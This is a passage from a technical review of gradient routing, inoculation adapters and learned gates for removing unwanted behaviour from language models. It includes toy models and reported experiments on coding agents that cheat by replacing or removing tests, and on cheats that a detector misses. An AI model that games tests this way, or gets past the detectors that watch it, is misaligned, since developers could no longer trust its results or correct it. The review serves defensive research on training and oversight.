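| Inoculation | Training the forget parameters on flagged examples alone lowers the loss on missed ones | The loss on missed examples stays high |
| Absorption | Missed examples change the forget parameters more than the retain parameters | Both sets change equally |

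Preempted exploration is consistent with the results of the arithmetic puzzle, where the undetected kinds of cheating never became common during training. It cannot explain the fine-tuning results, because that dataset was fixed. It also cannot explain the results in the small environments where the model kept using undetected cheats throughout training.

Ward and colleagues argue that, in the puzzle, missed cheats have a smaller advantage over the average once the model is already using detected ones. But their method leaves flagged attempts out of that average, so successful flagged cheats do not raise it. Detected cheats could crowd out missed ones in two other ways. Each attempt in which the model replaces the test is one fewer chance to discover another cheat, and if all the other attempts at a puzzle are flagged, a single missed cheat produces no update.

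In reinforcement learning, inoculation can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Suppose that a model either removes the check, with probability $\pi$, or works honestly, and that removing the check earns a fixed amount more. The expected push toward removing the check is then proportional to

$$\pi(1-\pi).$$

This is about 0.016 when $\pi$ is 1.6%, the starting rate in the puzzle, and 0.25 when $\pi$ is 50%. A forget adapter that makes removed checks more likely therefore produces more missed examples at first. The total push falls below its starting value only when $\pi$ exceeds 98.4%. A fixed dataset avoids this problem because better predictions do not add examples.

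### A model with two weights

A toy model, invented for this report and not taken from any of the papers, shows how inoculation and absorption differ. A network has a retain weight $a$ and a forget weight $b$, and its output is their sum. All examples show the same unwanted behavior and have a target output of 1. The detector flags a random share $p$ of the examples, which update only $b$. The rest update both weights.

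With a squared-error loss and small steps, the weights change in proportion to the remaining error $e=1-a-b$:

$$\frac{da}{dt}=(1-p)\,e,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=e .$$

Both weights start at 0, and $a$ always grows $1-p$ times as fast as $b$. Training stops when they sum to 1, so

$$a=\frac{1-p}{2-p}.$$

If the detector flags half of the examples, $a$ ends at one third and $b$ at two thirds, with flagged and missed examples contributing equally to $b$. Ablation sets $b$ to zero, so the network keeps a third of the behavior. With filtering, the network would keep all of the behavior, because the missed examples would train $a$ until the error was gone.

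In this version, a missed example changes both weights by the same amount, no matter how much $b$ has already learned. Flagged examples help only through inoculation, meaning that they reduce the remaining error. The LoRA adapters that Ward and colleagues tried first come close to this case.

The result changes if each weight is the product of two factors, as when a signal passes through one layer's weight and then the next layer's. Let $a=a_1a_2$ and $b=b_1b_2$, with equal factors in each product at the start. The equations become

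$$\frac{da}{dt}=2(1-p)\,e\,a,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=2\,e\,b .$$

Each weight now grows in proportion to its own size. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

$$\frac{a}{a_0}=\left(\frac{b}{b_0}\right)^{1-p},$$

where $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the starting values. Suppose both start at 0.001 and $p=0.5$. By the time $b$ has grown a hundredfold to 0.1, $a$ has grown only tenfold to 0.01. A missed example, which at first changed both weights equally, now makes only one eleventh of its change in $a$. This is absorption, and it reinforces itself.

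The table shows how much of the behavior remains in $a$ at the end of training. In the last column, the first factor of each product starts at 1 and the second at 0.

| Share flagged | Plain weights | Products, both start at 0.001 | Products, factors start at 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 44% | 21% | 43% |
| 50% | 33% | 3% | 30% |
| 80% | 17% | 0.4% | 13% |

The result depends heavily on the starting values. With equal factors and half of the examples flagged, $a$ ends at 3% if both products start at 0.001 but at 27% if they start at 0.1. In the last column, the large first factor lets both products grow quickly from zero, so a small early lead matters less and the results are close to those for plain weights. The adapters that Ward and colleagues used resemble this case, since their incoming weights start at random values and their outgoing weights at zero.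 A real adapter has many neurons and layers, so the table cannot be used to predict how well it will localize behavior, but it shows that separate neurons do not guarantee strong self-reinforcement.

Doubling the forget parameters' gradient on flagged examples, as Ward and colleagues do, makes $b$ grow in proportion to $1+p$ instead of 1. In the version that starts at 0.001 with 20% flagged, this lowers the final value of $a$ from 21% to 9%. These calculations assume simple gradient descent. Both Ward and colleagues and Roland and colleagues used variants of the Adam optimizer, which tend to equalize the step sizes of parameters with large and small gradients. That would weaken the advantage of whichever weight is already larger.

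The number of parameters in each set matters too. In the largest bilingual network that Shilov and colleagues trained, the retain parameters included about 31 times as many neurons and attention heads as the forget parameters. With 31 plain retain weights for every forget weight and 80% of examples flagged, the retain weights would end up with 86% of the behavior, compared with 12% for products that all start at 0.001. In the real network, failing to flag 20% of the Spanish stories left Spanish knowledge equivalent to ordinary training on only about 0.1% of all the Spanish text. This figure measures equivalent training data rather than a share of the behavior, but it is hard to reconcile with an even division among parameters.

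### Wanted skills and blind spots

The equations apply equally to wanted and unwanted behavior. Suppose all the examples show a useful skill and the detector flags 20% of them by mistake. In the version that starts at 0.001, about 79% of the skill ends up in $b$, and ablation deletes that share. Doubling the flagged gradient raises it to 91%. Even without false alarms, half of the skill would be in $b$. The mechanism that compensates for missed cheats therefore also makes false alarms more harmful.

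Anchor updates counteract this in the model by training $a$ toward 1 with $b$ switched off. Both kinds of training reach zero error only at $a=1$ and $b=0$, so with enough anchor updates the retain weight recovers the whole skill. But if the developer accidentally includes examples of a cheat in the anchor data, any steady supply of them would eventually move the entire cheat into $a$ too. Real training may end long before that, but this is another reason to keep unwanted examples out of the trusted pool.

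A blind spot eliminates the forget weight's advantage. Suppose removed checks have nothing in common with replaced tests, so the network needs a separate pair of weights for them. The detector never flags a removed check, so $p=0$ for this pair and the two weights share the behavior equally. Ablation removes half of the behavior, no matter how many replaced tests the detector catches. As with the hidden misbehavior in the two-cluster illustration, more training does not help. If there were many more retain parameters than forget parameters, the retain parameters could learn nearly all of the behavior.

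Most real blind spots probably lie between these extremes. Removing a check and replacing a test both involve editing the test file to pass it without solving the puzzle, but the edits differ. The forget parameters could absorb what the two cheats share while the retain parameters learn some of what differs. Ward and colleagues likewise expect their method to fail when what the forget adapter learns from detected cheats does not generalize to undetected ones.

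### Both sets of parameters have to run

DEMix runs only one expert per layer on each story, so its failure on missed stories is consistent with Cloud and colleagues' account. But the failure does not distinguish inoculation from absorption, since both require the forget parameters to be active. Any design in which a learned gate switches off the forget parameters for missed examples could have the same problem.

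Timing also matters, because adapters added after the shared model is trained cannot protect it while it trains on unlabeled text. When Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels, GRAM removed the sensitive subjects much more completely than the method that added adapters to a finished shared model. They credit absorption for GRAM's advantage, but inoculation would produce the same ranking.

Gradually raising a single module's weight in the computation from zero to one restored performance on its subject to the level of an ordinary model, while performance on general text stayed the same. Removing a module raised the loss mainly on a small number of words specific to its subject. These measurements show that the modules held specialized knowledge, but not how knowledge from unlabeled text got there.

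### What gradient norms show

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients themselves. They took a network trained on the bilingual stories and computed the gradient for individual test stories in Spanish and English, without any masks. For each set of parameters $\theta$, they divided the size of the gradient by the size of the parameters:

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla_\theta L\rVert}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

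This relative gradient norm adjusts for the much smaller size of the forget set. They compared it in four ways:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Spanish stories, forget and retain parameters | Larger for the forget parameters |
| English stories, forget and retain parameters | Larger for the retain parameters |
| Forget parameters, Spanish and English stories | Much larger for Spanish |
| Retain parameters, Spanish and English stories | Similar, slightly larger for English |

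Shilov and colleagues conclude that the results confirm self-reinforcing localization. The results do show that the forget parameters had specialized and that an unmasked Spanish story would still affect them strongly, as absorption requires. But the forget parameters had specialized while the network trained with perfect labels, so the retain parameters had never learned from a missed Spanish story. The measurements also describe one trained network, whereas self-reinforcement happens over the course of training. Testing it would require measuring the gradients repeatedly while the detector was missing examples.

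Adjusting for size can also make the forget parameters' share of the learning look larger than it is. Suppose the retain set has 31 times as many parameters as the forget set, with the same typical size, and the relative gradient norm is 0.2 for the forget set and 0.1 for the retain set. With simple gradient descent, each set immediately reduces the loss in proportion to the square of its unadjusted gradient norm. The shares are therefore proportional to $0.2^2=0.04$ and $31\times0.1^2=0.31$, so the retain parameters would account for 89% of the improvement even though their relative norm is half as large.

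The weak result for the retain parameters is harder to explain. If Spanish and English stories change these parameters by similar amounts, we might expect missed Spanish stories to teach them a lot of Spanish, but the measured leakage was at most 2% in the largest network. Shilov and colleagues note the discrepancy and suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. Large updates from different stories could point in different directions and cancel out, or they could change the retain parameters in ways that have little effect on Spanish after ablation.

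One can express the relevant direction exactly. Let $L_{\text{on}}$ be the loss on a missed example with the forget parameters running, and $L_{\text{off}}$ the loss on unwanted data after ablation. A small step of size $\eta$ on the missed example changes the second loss by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{off}}\approx-\eta\;\nabla_{\theta_R}L_{\text{off}}\cdot\nabla_{\theta_R}L_{\text{on}} .$$

A missed example leaks into the retain parameters to the extent that these two gradients point the same way. If they are perpendicular, the retain parameters can change a lot without the ablated network improving at the unwanted task. Tracking the gradients' inner product during training would measure leakage as it happens, which gradient norms alone cannot do.

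The results in reinforcement learning are less favorable. Ward and colleagues report that the gradient norms of the two adapters did not separate strongly in exploratory experiments in their small environments. They did not publish the measurements, and they describe their evidence for absorption as weak. Deleting the forget adapter still removed most cheating in these environments, including where undetected cheats had been common during training, so good removal does not require a clear separation in gradient norms. Removal may have worked because of inoculation, the direction of the updates, or the method's penalties in these environments.

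### Forget parameters that are frozen in advance

The best evidence about inoculation comes from experiments that make absorption impossible. The idea began with inoculation prompts, which instruct the model to show an unwanted trait during training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that this instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general.

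Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the instruction with trained weights. They first train an adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They then freeze it and train a new adapter on data that combine the unwanted trait with a wanted one. After training, they delete the frozen adapter. The frozen adapter cannot absorb any of an update, so any protection it gives must come from how it changes the network's predictions.

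In one of the nine experiments, the training data was harmful advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming harmful in general. The frozen adapter's own training data was ordinary chat questions with harmful answers, and included neither the French nor the sports advice. The adapter still reduced harmful behavior more than an inoculation prompt did, and the model learned about as much French with either method.

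In six of the experiments, adapters trained on such unrelated data worked about as well as adapters trained on the same questions as the main task. This is encouraging for blind spots, because it means a network can learn an unwanted trait from one set of examples and become less likely to learn it from different ones. But the researchers chose both sets to show the same trait, whereas a developer would not know whether two kinds of cheating are related in this way.

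A further experiment trained the model on French answers written in a cipher that shifts the first letter of each word by 7 places in the alphabet, the next by 8, and so on. No prompt could make the original model use this cipher, and an inoculation prompt did not stop the model from learning it. When trained with a frozen adapter that could already produce the cipher, the model learned French without reliably learning the cipher.

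Two observations support inoculation as the explanation. Attaching the adapter lowered the initial loss on the training data, as the mechanism requires. When Riché and colleagues replaced the adapter with random weights of the same overall size, the result was about the same as with ordinary training, so attaching an arbitrary frozen adapter is not enough.

The other control, an adapter trained on an irrelevant trait, still gave some protection in several experiments, although much less than the right adapter, and it also reduced the wanted trait. Inoculation does not explain this well, since an irrelevant adapter should not make the unwanted trait much easier to predict. Riché and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to show both traits only when the adapter was present.

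On average, though, the basic version retained less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompts did. A version that learned when to weaken the frozen adapter retained more but suppressed the unwanted trait less. The confidence intervals for the averages were wide, so it is unclear how much better these adapters are than the best alternatives.

### Frozen and trainable forget adapters compared

Ward and colleagues tested an inoculation adapter in their fine-tuning experiment on recorded coding attempts. They trained a forget adapter on the flagged cheats alone, froze it, and trained a retain adapter on all the other attempts, with anchor updates 1% of the time. GRAFT, which trains both adapters together, performed better. They conclude that inoculation by a fixed adapter is not the whole explanation.

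This is weaker support for absorption than it may seem. In the two-weight example, suppose a forget weight trained on flagged cheats covers 70% of what is needed to predict missed ones. If the forget weight is then frozen, the retain weight has to learn the remaining 30%. If it is a plain weight and keeps training, the two weights split the remainder equally, so the retain weight learns 15%. If both weights are products and the retain weight starts at 0.001, the retain weight ends at only 0.14%. A trainable forget adapter should therefore do better than a frozen one even without a growing advantage. To detect self-reinforcement, an experiment would have to measure how the division of updates changes over time.

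The comparison also uses one training run per method. Models trained with either method rarely cheated unless instructed to, so any large difference must have appeared when the prompt included that instruction. A model's behavior under that prompt can depend on how readily it follows instructions as well as on what it learned from missed cheats.

### Learning that depends on the deleted parameters

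Riché and colleagues raise another possibility. The new adapter may still learn something about the unwanted trait, but what it learns may build on the frozen adapter and stop working when that adapter is gone. In the two-weight model, one can represent this by adding a retain weight $c$ that has an effect only in combination with $b$:

$$\text{output}=a+b+c\,b .$$

Missed examples can change $c$ considerably, but setting $b$ to zero also removes $c$'s contribution. This could explain why the ablated network in the bilingual experiment knew almost no Spanish even though the retain parameters received sizable gradients from Spanish stories. This mechanism differs from absorption because the retain parameters do learn from the missed examples, and what is left of that learning stays in the deployed network.

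Riché and colleagues deleted the frozen adapter, then searched for prompts that would bring back harmful behavior. They tried prompts that negated the description of the trait, copied its sentence structure, used its keywords or referred to the subject of the training data. Models trained with inoculation prompts often became harmful in response. Models trained with the basic adapter showed no new weaknesses of this kind. The version that gated the frozen and new adapters in opposite directions showed some, but they were weaker than those from inoculation prompts.

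Riché and colleagues also used an automated auditor, which held 20 ten-turn conversations with each of several models. They pooled the prompts that had produced the most harm and tried them on every model. The prompts did not make models trained with the basic adapter significantly more harmful than the original model. The researchers consider this only weak evidence that no hidden triggers remain.

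Further training is a stronger test than prompting because it can rebuild missing parts of a computation. When Shilov and colleagues retrained their Wikipedia networks on biology, the masked network at first improved faster than a comparable filtered one. This could happen if the masked network kept knowledge that had depended on the deleted parameters, or if the deletion caused a simpler disruption that a few updates can repair, such as badly adjusted outputs. One could distinguish these explanations by reattaching the original forget parameters to a network whose retain parameters had never trained on missed examples. If training on missed examples had built knowledge that works only with the forget parameters, this network should perform worse on those examples than the original did before ablation.

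## Gates learned from the network they control

Most of the detectors discussed so far were fixed rules or classifiers outside the network. A developer could instead let the network's own activations decide which parameters an example updates. Such a gate needs no separate model, and it might recognize cheating that no keyword rule describes. But every update to the network also changes the gate, so an early mistake can affect how the gate treats later examples, the same risk of confirmation bias that arises in self-training.

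### The feedback loop in expert routing

The best-studied gates of this kind belong to mixture-of-experts models. These replace some layers with many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. For an input $x$, the layer's output is

$$y=\sum_i G(x)_i\,E_i(x),$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $G(x)_i$ is the weight that the router gives it, which is zero for experts it does not select. The router trains by backpropagation along with the experts. No label tells it which expert should handle which token.

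*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) scaled this design to thousands of experts and described its main problem, which was that the router tended to end up giving large weights to the same few experts. Those experts train faster and become more useful, so the router selects them even more.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Routing in Gradient Space*, capture the loop in two equations. Let $p$ be the share of the data that goes to the first of two experts and $\Delta$ its lead in competence over the second. With positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$,

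$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p}=c_1\Delta,\qquad \frac{d\Delta}{dt}=c_2\,(2p-1).$$

If the first expert starts with more than half of the data and is no less competent, $p$ approaches 1, even though nothing about the data favors that expert. With both constants equal to 1, a share of 51% grows to 90% after about 6.7 units of time and to 99% after about 7.9. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a text classifier that sent each example to one of eight experts, a single expert took over in 17 of 25 runs.

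Undoing such an imbalance can take more than removing its cause. In *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, Kiselev (2026) lets the router's preferences fade over time. If $y$ is the difference between the two experts' scores, then

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=a\tanh\frac{y}{2T}-\gamma y+h .$$

Here $a$ is the reinforcement an expert gets from being selected, $\gamma$ is the rate at which scores fade, $T$ controls how evenly the router spreads its choices, and $h$ is an outside preference for the first expert. If $a<2\gamma T$, there is only one stable state, in which the experts share the work equally when $h=0$. Above that threshold, the equal state becomes unstable and either expert can dominate. For example, with $\gamma=T=1$, $a=4$ and $h=0$, the dominant expert gets 98% of the data. It keeps its lead until the outside preference for the other expert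 exceeds 1.07.

*Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) shows that with two experts and simple gradient descent, a neglected expert can also be slow to recover, even when it has a steady advantage. Its recovery time is roughly inversely proportional to its starting probability, so recovery from 0.1% takes about ten times as long as from 1%. The paper also proves that in a simplified model with trainable experts and a single target, no expert's probability falls to zero in the long run, so concentration need not be permanent.

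### What load balancing fixes

Shazeer and colleagues added a loss that penalizes unequal use of the experts. For each batch, they summed the weights the router gave each expert and penalized the squared ratio of the sums' standard deviation to their mean. A second loss evened out the number of examples per expert, since one expert could still receive a few examples with large weights and another many with small ones. Later models use similar penalties, which work only if they are strong enough. In a small model by Kiselev, weak penalties left nearly all the data with one expert, while stronger ones reduced both the imbalance and the prediction error.

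Using experts equally is the wrong goal for a gate that should isolate rare behavior. If 1% of attempts involve cheating and a router divides all attempts equally between a forget expert and a retain expert, then 98% of the forget expert's examples are honest even when it receives every cheating attempt. Ablating that expert also deletes what it learned from the honest examples.

Balancing can also blur the distinctions between experts. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) point out in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* that when a token with internal state $x$ goes to an expert, the gradients of the router's weights for that expert and of the expert's input weights are both multiples of $x$. Both sets of weights therefore accumulate a record of the tokens the expert has processed. The usual balancing loss adds a multiple of every token's state to the router's weights for every expert,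 including experts that never processed the token.

Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters each to measure the effect. In the model with the balancing loss, the average cosine similarity between the router's weights for different experts was 0.57 to 0.63, depending on the layer. It was 0.13 to 0.32 in the other, which balanced the load by adjusting one number per expert. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) similarly found that the choice of expert revealed less about the text's subject area as the balancing loss got stronger.

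The conflict between balance and specialization depends on how much text the balancing covers. In *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), it was sharpest when the loss penalized unequal use of experts within each sequence, and it eased when the loss was computed over more sequences together. This makes sense because a text on one subject is unlikely to need all experts equally.

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) shows mathematically that a simplified router trained only for balance learns to ignore any feature the whole batch shares, because such a feature would push every token toward the same experts. In reinforcement learning, cheating could become such a feature once most attempts involve it, and a balanced router might then stop using it to distinguish between attempts.

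### Balanced use and specialization

Li and colleagues tested whether a router can instead learn to group examples that train the network in similar ways. Let $g_m$ be the gradient from a small group of examples $m$, and let $p_{mk}$ be the probability that the router sends this group to expert $k$. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, their method rewards the router for

$$\sum_k\frac{\left\lVert\sum_m p_{mk}\,g_m\right\rVert^2}{\sum_m p_{mk}} .$$

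Gradients in similar directions add up to a long vector, while opposing ones cancel. For example, three gradients of length 1 might have an inner product of 0.9 between the first two and 0.2 between every other pair. With two experts, assigning the first two gradients to the same expert scores 2.9, while either of the other pairings scores 2.2.

They compared this method, called gradient-aligned routing, with two balancing losses on mixtures of five to eight text classification tasks. The table gives averages over two pretrained models whose original weights stayed fixed. An expert counts as "in use" if it gets at least half the data it would get under an equal split. Purity is the share of an expert's total gradient size that comes from its most important task.

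| Training of the router | Accuracy | Experts in use | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 75.9% | 52% | 0.44 |
| Balancing loss per update | 75.6% | 73% | 0.44 |
| Balancing loss per small batch | 75.7% | 75% | 0.44 |
| Gradient-aligned routing | 77.0% | 62% | 0.56 |

The balancing losses increased the number of experts in use but did not make them more specialized. Grouping by gradients did make them more specialized, although 44% of an average expert's gradient size still came from other tasks.

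Attempts that cheat in the same way may have similar gradients, so this objective could group them without labels, but it may miss them when they are rare. Li and colleagues prove that if the gradients are fixed and each example goes to exactly one expert, the objective is equivalent to $k$-means clustering. The midpoint rule in the earlier two-cluster illustration is the simplest case of $k$-means, and it failed when misbehavior was rare. Clustering by gradients could likewise separate two common kinds of programming problem and leave rare cheats mixed in with both. Even if it did isolate the cheats, the developer would still need some labels to know which cluster to delete.

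### Networks that adapt to random gates

A learned gate can also fail because the rest of the network makes the gate's output unimportant. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, studied gates on attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens. For each token, the gate assigns every earlier position a weight between 0 and 1. The main experiment used a 31-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia text, with gates that added 1.3% to its parameters. For comparison, other copies of the model had gates with fixed random parameters.

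The next table gives perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. In the larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, some attention layers could adapt while the gates trained.

| Model | Parts that could adapt to the gate | Learned gate | Random gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 million parameters | Everything | 48.7 | 49.8 |
| 31 million parameters | Nothing | 37.3 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Nothing | 10.7 | 42.3 |
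| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 of 28 attention layers | 10.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8 of 28 attention layers | 10.5 | 17.4 |

When the whole small model could adapt, the learned gate outperformed the random gate by only 2.2% after 50,000 training steps. An ungated model reached 37.3, so learning the gate closed about 9% of the gap between the random gate and no gate. With the rest of the model frozen, the same kind of gate did nearly all its learning in 500 steps. In Qwen3-1.7B, results with the learned gate hardly changed as more layers adapted, while results with the random gate improved greatly.

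Aquino-Michaels calls this "routing absorption", meaning that the model adapts to whatever gate it has and the gate's choices lose their importance. "Absorption" has a different meaning in gradient routing. Aquino-Michaels suggests that this happens because the small model had about 80 times as many parameters as its gates, but did not test that explanation directly. The comparison in the small model used three runs per condition and one training length.

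The frozen results may not show that the gates learned which positions matter, because a gate of this type can match the ungated model by letting everything through. Better evidence comes from a test in which gates learned to imitate a frozen model's attention and could keep only 64 of 512 positions. They closed about 94% of the gap between selecting positions at random and selecting the best ones.

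A second test shows that a gate can be accurate without being useful. Aquino-Michaels trained new gates for two frozen models, one trained without a gate and one that had adapted to a gate. Both new gates predicted the 64 most important positions well, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.84 and 0.80. But when the models could use only the selected positions, their perplexities were 48.6 and 601.6. The second model had trained only with gradual weights, so the switch to all-or-nothing selection may account for part of its high perplexity.

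These gates change the network's output, whereas the masks in gradient routing change only its updates. The full network's performance is therefore an even poorer measure of a gate's quality in gradient routing. If a random gate sent a tenth of all examples to the forget parameters, the full network could still learn both honest work and cheating. The difference between this network and one trained with a learned gate would appear only after ablation, so researchers should ablate the forget parameters before comparing a learned gate with a random one that flags the same number of examples.

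### Steering vectors as detectors

In July 2026, a researcher posting on an online forum tried to build a detector for gradient routing from the network being trained. The detector was a steering vector, the average difference between the network's activations on cheating and honest solutions to the same problems. About 20 pairs of solutions are enough to compute the vector, and the attempts in training need no labels. The detector flags an attempt as cheating if its activations point strongly in the vector's direction.

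The model was Qwen3-4B, and the task was a set of programming problems in which a solution could replace the function that tests it. To save time, the researcher added four ready-made cheats to every batch for the first 30 steps. Routing with the steering vector then seemed to work perfectly:

| Direction used as the detector | Cheating after ablation |
|---|---|
| No routing | 32.3% |
| Cheating and honest solutions | 0% |
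| Vampires and werewolves | 0% |
| Random | 9.4% |

The third row is a placebo, a vector computed from texts about vampires and werewolves. It removed cheating just as well, despite having nothing to do with programming. This is probably because the added cheats came from another source, while the model had written all the honest solutions itself, so a detector could succeed by recognizing unfamiliar text. Each evaluation covered only 32 problems, so a true cheating rate of up to about 9% could still have produced a result of zero.

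The researcher then removed this flaw by collecting both cheats and honest solutions from the model's own attempts. The new test scored detectors with the $F_{0.5}$ measure, which gives precision more weight than recall:

$$F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P+R},$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. A detector with 90% precision and 64% recall, like the one in Kezendirane's study, would score 0.83. No steering vector scored above 0.45, and the placebo reached 0.37. Even a direction fitted to the true labels scored at most 0.69. At two of the four places in the network where the researcher measured activations or gradients, it scored below a vector made without those labels, so the scores were probably noisy. Full training runs confirmed that the steering vectors were too imprecise for routing.

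### Initialization without labels

The same researcher also tried to localize cheating without a gate. Each adapter had two halves, initialized from opposite signs of the difference between cheating and honest solutions. Both halves trained on every attempt. The researcher hoped that the half already pointing toward cheating would learn most of the cheating, so that the developer could delete that half afterward.

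The trained model cheated on 52.9% of attempts. Deleting the half meant for cheating cut this by 63%, to 19.5%, and the remaining model solved 17.2% of the problems honestly. The best results with labeled examples were much better, but this method required no detector during training.

The control makes even this result uncertain. When the researcher reversed the signs, so that the half meant for deletion started out pointing toward honest solutions, the model left after deletion cheated on 22% of attempts and solved 15% of problems. If the starting direction had determined where cheating went, the reversed version should have kept most of it. With 32 evaluation problems, the difference between 19.5% and 22% is less than one problem. Deleting half of a trained adapter may alone have caused most of the reduction. The runs also lasted only 30 steps of about 32 attempts each, on a single graphics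 processor.

The earlier two-weight model suggests that, without flags, initialization can at best give the forget weight a lead that persists but does not grow. In the version where each weight is the product of two equal factors, the ratio between the weights never changes if no example has a flag, so a forget weight that starts ten times as large as the retain weight ends with 91% of the behavior. The lead also helps only with cheating that resembles the developer's examples.

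### Retraining the detector during routing

No published experiment seems to have retrained a detector on the activations or outputs of the network whose updates it gates. The gate in the gridworld experiment by Cloud and colleagues learned along with the network, but from correct labels.

The closest comparison is Ahrac and colleagues' router, which has no trainable weights. Each expert keeps a running average of the internal states routed to it, and each new token goes to the experts whose averages are most similar to its own state. With small balancing adjustments, this router spread the load more evenly than the other methods they compared and raised perplexity only modestly. A gate can therefore learn from its own past decisions without collapsing. This stability does not show that a retrained detector would be accurate, though, because a mixture-of-experts model can work well with many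 divisions of labor, while a detector has to find a particular one.

The arithmetic puzzle that Ward and colleagues used for GRAFT would be a good place to test this, because simple rules can identify all three kinds of cheating there. Researchers could hide those labels from training and use them only to measure the results. The detector would be a small classifier that reads the model's activations and starts with labels for replaced tests only. The runs would differ in how the flags arise:

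- The classifier never changes and reads a frozen copy of the original model.
- The classifier never changes but reads the model in training.
- The classifier retrains at intervals on its own latest flags.
- The classifier retrains on its own flags and on a fixed set of correctly labeled attempts.
- The flags are random but equally frequent.

The first two runs would show how much the detector drifts just because the network changes, and the third would add the effect of training the detector on its own errors.

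If the classifier were retrained on its own flags, an unflagged attempt that removed a check would become an example of honest work, which doesn't happen with a fixed detector. The classifier would then learn to ignore removed checks, and the retain adapter would continue learning to remove them.

False alarms could reinforce themselves through the forget adapter. Suppose the classifier flags a few honest solutions written in an unusual style. Only the forget adapter learns from them, so it may become more active whenever that style appears. If the classifier reads activations affected by this adapter, it could then more easily associate the style with a flag, and flag more of it. Ahrac and colleagues found a similar link in several trained mixture-of-experts models, where experts responded more strongly to tokens that the router scored higher for them. Reading the activations with the forget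 adapter switched off would remove its direct effect on the classifier, although the retain adapter would still change.

The warning sign would be a classifier whose confidence and agreement with its own earlier flags rise while its accuracy on independently labeled attempts falls. The full model's success rate could fail to show the damage, because both adapters are still present. Researchers would have to ablate copies of the model during training and measure honest success and each kind of cheating separately.

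A small number of correct labels might not stop the drift. If Kiselev's equation described a classifier's preference for flagging some kind of attempt, $h$ would represent the influence of the correct labels. A wrong preference would persist if the classifier's own flags reinforced it strongly and $h$ were below the threshold, but even a few correct labels would eventually correct it if that reinforcement were weak.

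Evidence that does not depend on the gate's choices would help most. *CounterRoute* (2026) collects such evidence for a model that chooses between two ways of answering each question. If the model always followed its own choice, it might reinforce its initial preference before it had learned how well the alternative worked. Training therefore starts by trying both ways on every question, and later does so on 30% of them. The equivalent for a detector would be to check a random sample of attempts throughout training, whether or not the detector flagged them. To find rare mistakes sooner, researchers could also check the attempts on which the retrained classifier and its original version disagree.
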